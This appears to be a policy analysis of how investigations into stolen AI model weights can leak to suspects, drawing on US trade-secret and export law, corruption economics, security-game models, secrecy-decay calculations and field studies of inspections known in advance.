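# Insider leakage and the enforcement of controls on stolen AI model weights

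## Model weights, the rules that protect them, and the meaning of insider leakage

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit agency of the US Congress, defines them as numerical parameters that make some operations inside a model count for more than others. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly against large amounts of data, and the developer then saves them in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer may never find out.

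Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. If someone steals the weights, the authorities will want to search the thief's home, seize the copies and make an arrest. These steps work best when the thief does not expect them, because a thief who has been warned can make more copies, hide them, wipe the evidence or flee. Insider leakage occurs when the warning comes from someone with a legitimate reason to know about the plans, such as a police officer, a court clerk or an analyst on the company's own security team.

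Model weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense lies in producing them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that governments approve frontier models (the most capable of their day) before companies develop or deploy them, describes the weights as little more than a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the file is in the same position as if they had trained the model, but without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government might detect and respond to AI emergencies, including a foreign state's theft of weights, makes a slightly more cautious claim. The weights embody the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, but only in some cases would they let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost. Running a frontier model at scale takes many specialised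 chips, which a state or a large company has. A lone employee probably doesn't have them and needs a buyer, so enforcement may have two targets, the thief and the recipient.

Copying the file, however, is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it takes less than a quarter of an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and just over two hours over a one-gigabit office line. Someone warned the evening before a search would have plenty of time to copy it.

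### Theft and distillation

News reports about "stolen" AI often concern distillation, not the theft of weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends questions through the stronger model's ordinary interface and trains on the answers, without accessing its weights. The result is an imitation with gaps. The technique is standard, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

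In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from the models' outputs through millions of requests, using pools of premium accounts and a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also think the Chinese government probably knew. They do not allege that anyone took a weights file.

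The difference matters greatly for enforcement because a developer can watch, slow down or cut off the requests that distillation depends on, but cannot cut off a stolen file running on someone else's machines. Secrecy plays some part in both cases, though. The agencies advise providers to route suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, and to alter the answers that confirmed distillers receive. They also advise telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model's behaviour changes in this way, which means more people know about the countermeasures.

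### The rules in December 2026

US law protects weights mainly as trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code covers stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and carries up to 15 years in prison. Section 1832 covers theft for anyone else's economic benefit and carries up to 10 years. Both require the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep the secret, so a developer's lax security weakens the case against someone who steals its weights.

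The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal civil claim and allows a court, in extraordinary circumstances, to order a seizure without first hearing the other side. The applicant must show, among other things, that the other side would destroy, move or hide the material if it had notice, and must not have publicised the request.

Export controls govern where a file goes, regardless of who owns it, and this law has changed twice in two years. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new category of controlled technology for weights, ECCN 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the category covered models trained with 10^26 computing operations or more, a level that BIS believed no model had yet reached. Exporters would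 have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have presumed refusal for most of them. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that helping certain foreign customers train a model covered by the rule carried a substantial risk of unlicensed export, because weights are digital.

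Commerce never enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and that it planned to rescind it. GAO found a year later that the rule was still in the regulations and that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. A new regulation formally ended the original rule on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the regulation as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers and did not mention weights. Two law-firm briefings, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), report that it deletes the weights category. Holland & Knight adds that it also removes the companion provision that extended US control to weights produced abroad.

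As of December 2026, the United States has no export category written for model weights. The Commerce Department claims authority over models under more general provisions. On 12 June it used them to send Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions that month.

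The legal basis for extending export controls to AI models is shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, notes that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and an Anthropic customer has sued. Even if the courts side with Commerce, a letter of this kind is addressed to the company that receives it and seems unlikely to do much against a thief. The obvious way to charge a thief is still under the trade-secret statutes.

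The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, takes a softer approach. It told the defence and intelligence agencies and the Energy Department to set up partnerships, within 120 days, with companies willing to accept help in securing their most advanced AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, vetting of personnel and better protection for data centres. This part of the memorandum creates no crime and imposes no duty on companies. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen, a former NSA official, interprets such partnerships as an incentive that the government offers to firms whose technology it depends on and cannot replicate. Vetting may reduce leakage by keeping out some unreliable people, but sharing threat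 intelligence could increase it, because more people in both government and the companies would know whom the government suspects. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the president in September adds little protection against leakage. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but weight theft is not among the reported terms.

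The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives malicious misuse relatively little attention, while the Code demands extensive cybersecurity measures. (The delays that the EU agreed in 2026 concern a separate set of duties, for "high-risk" systems.) Companies that sign the Code undertake to report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. The Office may therefore hear of a theft while investigators elsewhere are still trying to keep it secret.

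### From first suspicion to recovery

No government has publicly completed an enforcement action against someone who stole model weights. The closest guide is how a US trade-secret case usually proceeds.

| Stage | What happens | Who learns of it in the company | Who learns of it in government and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | Monitoring flags an odd transfer, a colleague reports something, or an intelligence agency passes on a tip | Security analysts, in-house lawyers, a few executives | Often nobody; otherwise the agency behind the tip |
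| Quiet investigation | The company preserves its logs and calls the FBI; agents and prosecutors gather records | Also the engineers who pull the logs, outside lawyers, forensic consultants | FBI staff, prosecutors, perhaps Commerce and intelligence officials; grand jurors; staff at cloud firms, phone companies and banks |
| Sealed charges | A grand jury indicts or a judge approves a complaint, and the court keeps the papers secret | Executives and lawyers, if prosecutors tell them; likely witnesses | Judges and court clerks; for a suspect abroad, diplomats and foreign police |
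| Search or arrest | Agents enter homes and offices, take devices and detain the suspect | Staff who cut off the suspect's access at an agreed hour | Search teams, local police, border officers |
| Recovery | Investigators trace copies and ask hosts and other governments to seize or delete them | Engineers who can identify the file | Forensic examiners, foreign partners and, by now, the suspect |

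At first, only the company may know about the suspected leak, and it must decide whether to cut off the suspect's access. Doing so prevents another copy but alerts the suspect. Leaving the access in place keeps the inquiry quiet but risks letting the suspect copy the file again.

Once the FBI gets involved, the number of people who know about the case grows quickly, partly because the law requires it. Prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department's headquarters before they charge anyone with economic espionage for a foreign government. A federal grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to indict, has 16 to 23 members. Federal rules require those jurors and the prosecutors to keep the proceedings secret, but they don't bind witnesses, so those rules allow an engineer who testifies about server logs to discuss the testimony with others. An email or cloud company that hands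 over a customer's records may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it, which federal law allows when notice would lead to flight or the destruction of evidence.

A judge can seal an indictment until the suspect is in custody. If the suspect lives abroad, that may take years, and every official who joins the case in that time could leak it. An arrest in a foreign country usually requires telling that country's ministries and police, whom the United States cannot screen or discipline in the ordinary way.

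Stolen weights, unlike a stolen painting, can be copied, so investigators who seize a drive containing them have only one copy, and no test will show whether others remain. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes a parallel point about models whose developers release the weights on purpose: the developers lose control after publication. Much of the value of surprise therefore lies in reaching the file before more copies are made. A leak that warns the thief of the investigation does less damage if the thief passed the weights on before anyone suspected anything, though investigators can still lose their evidence and the chance to make an arrest.

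### What counts as insider leakage

Insider leakage is the disclosure of a planned or current enforcement action by someone with authorised knowledge of it, in a way that reaches the target. An enforcement action is a step against a suspected thief or recipient, such as an inspection, search, arrest, seizure or sanction. The definition applies whatever the motive, so it covers both an officer who sells the date of a raid and an analyst who carelessly mentions the inquiry to a friend who shares a flat with the suspect. US criminal law is narrower. Section 2232 of the criminal code punishes advance notice of a search or seizure with up to five years in prison, but only if the person gave the notice in order to prevent the seizure, so it does not cover the analyst.

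People use "insider" and "leak" for several other things, and the remedies differ.

An employee who copies the weights commits theft, but they are a source of leakage only if they also learn of an investigation and pass that information on. A thief on the security team would be especially well placed to do both, because they might receive the first alert.

Whistleblowers disclose what they believe to be wrongdoing, usually by their employer, to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Telling a regulator that a company guards its weights badly doesn't warn a thief. Most leaks to the press don't either, because they concern products or boardroom quarrels. But a news story about a search planned for next week can warn the suspect, so it counts as insider leakage if the reporter's source had authorised knowledge of the search.

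Suspects can also learn of a search without an insider's help. A thief who hacks into an investigator's email can find the date, and vetting staff would not prevent this. Suspects can also guess that a search is coming, for instance when the company recalls their laptop for unscheduled maintenance. Investigators who arrive at an empty flat often can't tell whether the suspect had help from an insider, hacked the investigation or guessed. Counting only proven leaks therefore probably understates insider leakage, while counting every failed raid as a leak would overstate it.

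### The public record

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. The most prominent official accusation of 2026 is about distillation, and the best-known criminal case, against a former Google engineer, concerned documents about chips and data-centre software.

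Two older episodes come close. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies stayed in circulation. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders, who then passed it on without permission, so these were illicit transfers that required no break-in.

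"Publicly confirmed" is also a demanding standard. A company may not notice that its weights have been stolen, and if it does, it has strong commercial reasons to stay quiet. The government may prefer to watch the thief for a while, and any charges may be under seal.

No public case shows an official or a company employee warning someone who stole model weights about an investigation. Since no theft is on record, the lack of such cases is almost no evidence of how often warnings would occur. Better evidence comes from fields where people have had to keep upcoming inspections and arrests secret for decades, such as workplace regulation, policing and counter-proliferation (stopping the spread of dangerous weapons and technology). Findings about how often people leak, and why, probably apply reasonably well to AI. Findings about the resulting harm apply less well, because a smuggler with a day's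 warning has to move crates, while a thief can transfer a terabyte of weights in a couple of hours over a decent connection.

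## What economic and game models predict when a target may be warned

Economists have written about corrupt enforcement since the 1970s. In most of their models, an officer takes a bribe when the money outweighs the risk of losing the job, so the state can deter bribery by making the job worth keeping. These models apply only partly to officials who sell warnings, because they assume the officer has already caught the offender and takes money to drop the case. Computer scientists have separately studied guards and inspectors whose plans leak. How long an investigation will stay secret is fairly simple to calculate, but the result depends heavily on a leak rate that nobody has measured.

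### What it costs to keep an officer honest

The economists Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would hurt. Aidt, in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, a survey of the field, turns this into a formula. Suppose a tax collector could earn w₀ in the private sector, has the chance of a bribe b, and faces a probability p of being caught and dismissed for taking it. Honesty then pays if the collector's wage is at least

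w₀ + b × (1 − p) / p.

If the state catches half of those who take bribes, the extra pay has to equal the bribe. If it catches one in ten, the extra pay has to be nine times the bribe, and if it catches one in fifty, 49 times. For a $50,000 bribe, that means $450,000 at one in ten and $2.45 million at one in fifty, in every period when such an offer might arrive. A prison term or fine for the collector reduces the extra pay needed, but high pay is a poor substitute for catching people.

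Becker and Stigler proposed making the scheme cheaper by having each new officer post a bond equal in value to the temptation. The officer would receive the interest as extra salary and get the bond's value back as a pension, but would lose everything if caught. Aidt notes that many recruits could not raise the money. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, doubt that this explains why such bonds are so rare in private firms, since employers could still take whatever cash new staff have. They think bonds are probably rare because the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and harsh punishments damage morale. Firms instead spend heavily on monitoring their staff. AI companies may be a partial exception, because employees who are dismissed usually forfeit their unvested shares. Those shares work much like a bond until they vest, and police forces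 have little comparable except the pension.

Modest increases in pay or penalties can also backfire. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) models an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take a bribe to under-report it. In the model, a higher penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution. A small increase in the reward for honest reporting or the penalty for lying may only raise the bribe the inspector demands, and it takes a large increase to stop the bribery. Field experiments on auditors' pay and assignment have since tested related ideas.

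*Casual Police Corruption and the Economics of Crime* (Bowles and Garoupa, 1997) examines a chance encounter between an arresting officer and a criminal. A follow-up with the same main title (Chang, Lai and Yang, 2000) sets out the bargaining. The officer wants at least enough to cover the expected punishment for corruption. The criminal will pay up to the fine for the crime, discounted for the chance that someone uncovers the bribe and the criminal has to pay the fine anyway. Any price between those two amounts suits both of them. Raising the fine for the original crime widens the gap, so more officers become corrupt. In Bowles and Garoupa's version, the higher fine still deters crime, but less than with honest police. The same logic suggests that longer sentences for stealing model weights would raise the price thieves are willing to pay for help.

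*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) gives a numerical example of how corruption weakens deterrence. An offence carries a $10,000 fine and the state catches 11% of offenders, so an offender expects to lose $1,100. People's gains from offending are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, so the law deters 55% of them. If officers take bribes and have most of the bargaining power, they settle for $7,000, which cuts the expected cost of offending to $770. Corrupt officers also threaten to frame innocent people, so someone who obeys the law still expects to lose $231 in extortion payments. Offending therefore costs only $539 more than obeying, and the law deters about 27% of people.

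Polinsky and Shavell then add fines for corruption and rewards for officers who report offenders. In their example, a reward of $8,000 would end bribery but give officers a strong reason to frame innocent people. The best policy pays only $638, just low enough to make framing unprofitable. Officers still take bribes, now $7,546 each, and deterrence recovers to roughly 47%. A sensible government might therefore knowingly tolerate some corruption, because rewards large enough to end it would encourage officers to frame innocent people.

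### How selling a warning differs

An officer needs authority over a case to drop it, and Aidt lists discretionary power of this kind among the necessary conditions for corruption. Giving a warning requires only knowledge. The clerk who files the sealed papers can't release the suspect but can pass on the date of the search, and so can the engineer who pulled the server logs. A thief who wants the case dropped has to corrupt whoever is in charge of it, but if forty people know about the search, any one of them can provide a warning, even if the other 39 are honest.

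Warnings are also harder to trace than dropped cases. An officer who drops a case leaves a closed file with a name on it, which an auditor can reopen, while a warning leaves only an empty flat, which could have other explanations. The probability of catching the seller is therefore probably much lower than for ordinary bribery, and Aidt's formula is extremely sensitive to that probability. Someone who would need double pay to resist fixing a case might need many times that to resist selling a warning.

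Rewards also become much less effective. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, an officer who takes a bribe has to give up the reward for reporting the offender, but a person who sells a warning can still write up the evidence, join the raid and take credit for the earlier work. The agency could pay a bonus for successful raids, but split among forty people it would be small compared with what a thief might offer.

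A thief could offer a large sum for a warning. To have a case dropped, the thief will pay at most what the punishment would cost. A warning can also save the stolen file, so the most the thief will pay is the reduction in the chance of capture multiplied by the total cost of capture, including the loss of the file. Suppose a hypothetical thief puts the cost of prison at $2 million and can sell the weights for $5 million. If a warning cuts the chance of capture from 50% to 10%, it is worth 40% of $7 million, or $2.8 million. The market value of the weights therefore matters more here than the criminal penalty. The buyer of the warning may also be a foreign state, for which the price is trivial.

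On the other hand, warnings are hard to sell. An officer who has just arrested someone can ask that person for a bribe on the spot. An official who wants to sell a warning has to find the suspect, who often doesn't know that an investigation exists. The approach itself then gives away much of the information, because a suspect who hears that someone at the courthouse has news for them can guess what it is about. Sales to strangers should therefore be fairly rare. The problem doesn't arise when a criminal group or an intelligence service already has the official on a retainer, or when the official warns a friend or relative for free. None of the pay models covers the analyst who leaks through carelessness, which higher wages would not prevent.

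The damage from a warning also differs from the damage in Polinsky and Shavell's model of bribery. They treat a bribe as a transfer of money after the harm is done, which works like a smaller fine, so the only loss they count is weaker deterrence. With stolen model weights, much of the harm may still be to come when the thief is warned, because the thief can use the extra hours to pass the file on.

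*Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012), a review of empirical studies, found robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that the effects of anti-corruption policies often fade as officials find other ways to make money. An officer who can no longer take bribes to drop cases may sell warnings instead, so a force that audits closed files carefully may still have leaks.

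### Security games with a leak

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender with too few guards to cover every target. In the usual version, called a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first by committing to a random plan, such as covering each airport checkpoint with a certain probability. The attacker studies the probabilities and picks the best target, but doesn't know where the guards are today. Planners have used such models in practice, including for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. An export-control office that can visit only some of the data centres on its list has much the same problem.

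*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) models an attacker who may find out, before choosing where to attack, whether one particular target is guarded that day. The defender has k guards for n targets, and whatever the defender gains the attacker loses. In one version chance decides which target the attacker may find out about, and in the other the attacker chooses a target to watch and learns with some probability whether it is guarded.

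Their small example has four targets and two guards. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 if the target is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. Without leaks, the defender should guard each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the others one-third of the time, for an average result of zero. Many different plans for placing the guards produce those rates, but their results differ greatly once the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard.

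| Plan | Average result without a leak | Average result if target 1's status leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Same coverage, spread over all six possible pairs | 0 | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1; send the other guard to 2 (5/9 of the time), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The first plan is the worst because an attacker who sees target 1 can work out where both guards are. The third is the best possible plan against this leak. It keeps target 1 in the same state every day, so the attacker learns nothing by looking. The tradeoff is a slightly worse result when there is no leak. A company could similarly recall laptops and change access rights on a regular schedule, so that an employee who sees one of these steps can't tell whether an investigation prompted it.

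Finding the best plan when information may leak is hard in general. Without leaks, the planner needs only the probability of covering each target. With leaks, the planner also needs to know how often each pair of targets is guarded at the same time, because an attacker who learns about one target can draw conclusions about the other. Xu and colleagues proved that optimising over these pairs is NP-hard. Their proof shows that a fast method would also solve the well-known problem of picking a fixed number of nodes in a network with as many links among them as possible. No known method solves every large case of that problem quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Listing every arrangement of guards soon becomes impractical too, since 10 guards and 20 targets allow 184,756 arrangements, while 20 guards and 40 targets allow about 138 billion.

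The problem becomes manageable if the planner knows that only a few targets could leak, because the computing time then doubles with each additional leaky target but grows only moderately with the total number of targets. In the experiments, the optimal method took about three minutes per game, so for one agency's inspection schedule, computing time is probably less of an obstacle than knowing where the leaks are.

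Xu and colleagues tested their methods on data from Los Angeles airport and on simulated games with 20 targets, ten guards and random payoffs, averaging most results over 50 games. A leak from a single target sharply reduced the defender's results, especially when the attacker chose which target to watch. The best plan that accounted for leakage lost about half as much to it as the traditional plan in the simulated games, and about 65% as much on the airport data. When only a few targets could leak, the best plan came close to the result with no leak at all. Two simpler methods, which keep the usual coverage but make the daily arrangement as unpredictable as possible, did almost as well as the best plan when any target might leak.

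The attackers in these calculations make perfect use of all the information they get, so the calculated losses are probably larger than real attackers would cause. The ranking of the plans seems more reliable than the percentages.

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) explains why partial secrecy is fragile. In its example, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, on a schedule that mixes three routes. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always work out an unguarded area for the afternoon. The paper proves that when guards are scarce and all of them are in use, learning about one target whose protection varies always reveals something about the others.

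Compartmentation, the practice of limiting each part of a secret to the people who need that part, reduces what each person can give away, but by less than the formal limits on access would suggest, because people can guess at parts they weren't told. An analyst who knows only that the FBI has asked for one engineer's door records doesn't know the date of the search, but can guess that something is coming and who it concerns.

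Xu and colleagues also argue in the 2018 paper against tailoring a plan too closely to a suspected leak. The defender usually doesn't know what is leaking, and planning for the wrong leak can be worse than ignoring leaks. An attacker may also plant false hints about a leak to draw guards away from the real target. Xu and colleagues instead recommend the most random schedule that keeps the desired coverage. When the paper was written, a version of this approach was in pre-deployment testing for scheduling US air marshals.

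Security games fit routine inspections of many sites much better than the pursuit of one thief. An inspectorate can choose among dozens of data centres every month. Investigators with one suspect and one flat to search can randomise only the timing, and often not by much, because they have to wait for a judge's approval. But they can set the date late, so that there is no date to leak for most of the investigation.

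### How secrecy decays with people and time

The chance that a single investigation stays secret depends on how many people know about it and for how long. Multiplying the two gives the exposure, E, in person-months. If each person independently leaks with the same small probability p each month, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^E.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who knows the secret has a 0.5% chance per month of leaking it. Forty people over six months make 240 person-months, so the chance that nobody leaks is 0.995^240, or about 30%. Twelve people over two months make 24 person-months, which raises that chance to 0.995^24, or about 89%. If half of the cases without a leak end in arrest, and none of the cases with a leak do, the arrest rate is about 15% for the larger, longer case and 44% for the smaller, shorter one.

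The leak rate drives these results, so it is worth varying.

| Chance that a person leaks in a month | Secret kept: 40 people, 6 months | Arrest rate | Secret kept: 12 people, 2 months | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 39% | 98% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 15% | 89% | 44% |
| 2% | 1% | under 1% | 62% | 31% |

A monthly rate of 0.5% means that about one person in 17 would leak within a year. That seems high for screened federal agents and may be low for a police force with serious corruption. At 0.1%, the large team's arrest rate is about ten percentage points lower than the small team's, but its extra expertise might justify the loss. At 2%, the large investigation has almost no chance of succeeding.

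Delaying briefings lowers the risk of a leak even if the final team is just as big. Suppose that in a six-month investigation, 5 people know for the first three months, 15 for the next two and all 40 only in the last month. Compared with briefing all 40 at the start, exposure falls from 240 to 85 person-months, and at the 0.5% rate the chance of keeping the secret rises from 30% to 65%.

The assumption that a warned suspect always escapes is too pessimistic, because some people ignore warnings and others have nowhere to go. If a fifth of leaked cases still end in arrest, the rates in the main example become 29% and 47%, and the small team's advantage shrinks from 29 percentage points to 18.

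### How much warning a thief needs

Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit line takes about 2.2 hours (eight trillion bits at a billion bits per second). Real transfers are somewhat slower, and a model stored at two bytes per parameter takes twice as long as one stored at one byte. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. Uploading the same terabyte takes 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and more than four and a half days at 20 megabits per second.

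But the thief doesn't have to use the internet. An external drive that writes one gigabyte per second can store a full copy in about 17 minutes, and a friend can carry it out of the building. If someone on the search team reveals the plan the evening before, the thief has perhaps ten hours, enough to make dozens of copies. The company's limits on outgoing traffic can't prevent this because the file has already left the company.

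So even a short warning can stop investigators from recovering the stolen weights. Escaping arrest usually takes longer, because the suspect needs money, travel documents and a country that won't send them back. If the leak comes on the eve of a search, investigators may lose the file and the evidence but still be able to arrest the suspect. With weeks of warning, the suspect may escape too.

Secrecy can help investigators recover the file only if the thief hasn't already shared it. Suppose that 30% of thieves still hold the only stolen copy when investigators are ready to act (again an invented figure). Raising the chance of surprise from 30% to 89% then raises the chance of recovery from at most 9% to at most 27%. Surprise raises the arrest rate more, because an arrest doesn't depend on how many copies exist.

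### Testing the assumptions

The exposure calculation treats people as independent and equally likely to leak, but corruption tends to cluster. Chang and colleagues extended Bowles and Garoupa's model by adding a social norm among police officers. Officers caught taking bribes feel shame, but they feel less of it when more of their colleagues take bribes too. Above a certain threshold of corruption, the norm collapses and everyone becomes corrupt. Two similar forces can therefore end up with very different levels of corruption, so how much ten more people add to the risk of a leak depends on the unit they come from.

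The pattern of leaking also affects which remedy works. Suppose 3% of staff sell every secret they get and the rest never leak. A team of 40 then has about a 30% chance of keeping a secret, as in the main example. A team of 12 has only a 69% chance, compared with 89% before, because a seller passes on the news in the first week and finishing sooner no longer helps. An agency that saw 70% of its large investigations leak couldn't tell from that number alone whether to work faster or screen its staff better. The timing of the leaks would be better evidence, since sellers should leak soon after they join a case.

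The forty people also do not all know equally useful things. Suppose ten know the suspect and the plan, while thirty handle only fragments and are a tenth as likely to give a useful warning. The effective exposure drops from 240 to 78 person-months, and the chance of keeping the secret rises to 68%. This probably overstates the benefit of compartmentation somewhat, because people can infer a lot from fragments.

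The calculation also assumes that the suspect believes the warning. Anonymous tips are often wrong, and a nervous thief may hear several false alarms. A rational suspect acts when the chance that the warning is true, multiplied by what acting would save, exceeds what acting would sacrifice. The suspect would need a credible source before fleeing, which means giving up a job, a home and perhaps a family, but even a vague rumour is enough to justify making another copy, which takes only a few minutes and a storage drive. Doubt about a warning is therefore more likely to keep a suspect from fleeing than from copying the file. A careful thief may make hidden copies on the first day without any warning, and a later leak would then make recovery only slightly harder.

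The most doubtful assumption is that a small, fast team catches as many unwarned suspects as a large, slow one. The small team may lack the forensic staff, foreign contacts or time to build a case. Under US procedure, a team of 12 may not be possible, because a grand jury alone has at least 16 members. A team that small would have to ask a judge to approve a complaint and go to the grand jury only after the arrest.

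The case for very small teams is strong where leaks are common but fairly weak where they are rare. At a leak rate of 0.5%, the large team arrests 15% of suspects. The small team arrests more than that if it catches over 17% of the suspects who get no warning, compared with the large team's 50%. At a leak rate of 0.1%, it has to catch over 40% of them, and losing a few good specialists could easily wipe out its advantage.

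A leaker is also more likely to be caught in a small team, a benefit the calculation leaves out. If a secret known to 12 people gets out, investigators have 12 people to question instead of 40. In Aidt's formula, the higher the chance of being caught, the less pay it takes to keep someone honest, so each member of a small team should be less tempted to sell a warning than the same person would be in a large one.

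## Field studies of inspections known in advance

A leak does harm only if the inspection's target acts on it. Nobody can test this on people who steal model weights, but economists have measured what restaurants, nursing homes, hospitals and local governments do when they know or can guess that an inspector is coming. On average, they improve quickly and relapse soon after the inspector leaves. A well-documented criminal case also involves an American coal mine whose guards warned the miners whenever inspectors arrived.

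### Restaurants with an hour's notice

Casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas often contain several restaurants, and a health inspector may check a few of them in one visit. The first inspection is a surprise, but the other restaurants have some time to notice that an inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, used the starting times of 8,375 inspections at 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits (penalty points) and found 31% more critical violations, the ones most directly linked to food poisoning. Later restaurants had an average of 84 minutes between the inspector's arrival and their own inspection.

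The extra violations were mostly ones that staff could fix quickly. In the first restaurant, inspectors found about 26% more lapses that a manager can stop with a reminder, such as cooks not washing their hands, but only about 5% more problems that take longer to fix, such as bad plumbing and pests. This makes it less likely that inspectors started with the restaurant they expected to be worst, or got tired and missed things later in the day, because then they should also have found more pests in the first restaurant. The results also held when Makofske controlled for each restaurant's previous score and left out inspections late in an inspector's shift.

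*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) had earlier found smaller effects in Los Angeles County. The data gave only the date of each inspection, so the paper compared days when a restaurant had the only inspection in its building with days when inspectors checked several there. Across 9,545 inspections, inspectors found 7.75% more violations, and 16% more of the most serious kind, when they checked only one restaurant in the building. The true effect is probably larger, because one restaurant in each building still had no warning on the busier days, and the data don't show which one.

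Neither study had data on whether restaurant staff noticed the inspector. Some staff at the far end of a large casino presumably didn't, so a warning that certainly reached the kitchen would probably have a larger effect than the averages in these studies.

### Appointments and published calendars

The pandemic created a cleaner test when Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call in May 2020. Video inspections required an appointment, while most other kitchens still got surprise visits. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, compared 619 of the kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that did not. Because an inspector can easily miss a dirty floor on a video call, the main comparison used five rules that staff had to show they were following, with a thermometer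 or chemical test strip. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules, and the drop disappeared once surprise visits resumed.

The drop could reflect last-minute preparation or, as the county hoped, better habits that staff learned from the calls. Last-minute preparation fits the timing much better, because about 94% of the drop appeared at a kitchen's first video inspection, before the staff could have learned anything from one.

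The appointments also seem to have made kitchens more careless between inspections. Across all rules, Makofske found 41% fewer violations in video inspections than before the pandemic, but 28% more in the first surprise visit afterwards. The increase is less certain because the surprise visits resumed long after the pandemic began, and by then hospitals and nursing homes may have had staffing troubles that ordinary restaurants did not. Makofske found no sign of a separate pandemic effect on these kitchens, but that check covered only the five rules and the first month or so.

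The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below certain limits. To save money, it lets many monitoring stations run only every sixth day, and it publishes the schedule before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate pollution on the other five days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and there was almost no gap when the air was comfortably clean. Those responsible apparently reduced pollution for monitored days only when they risked exceeding the limit.

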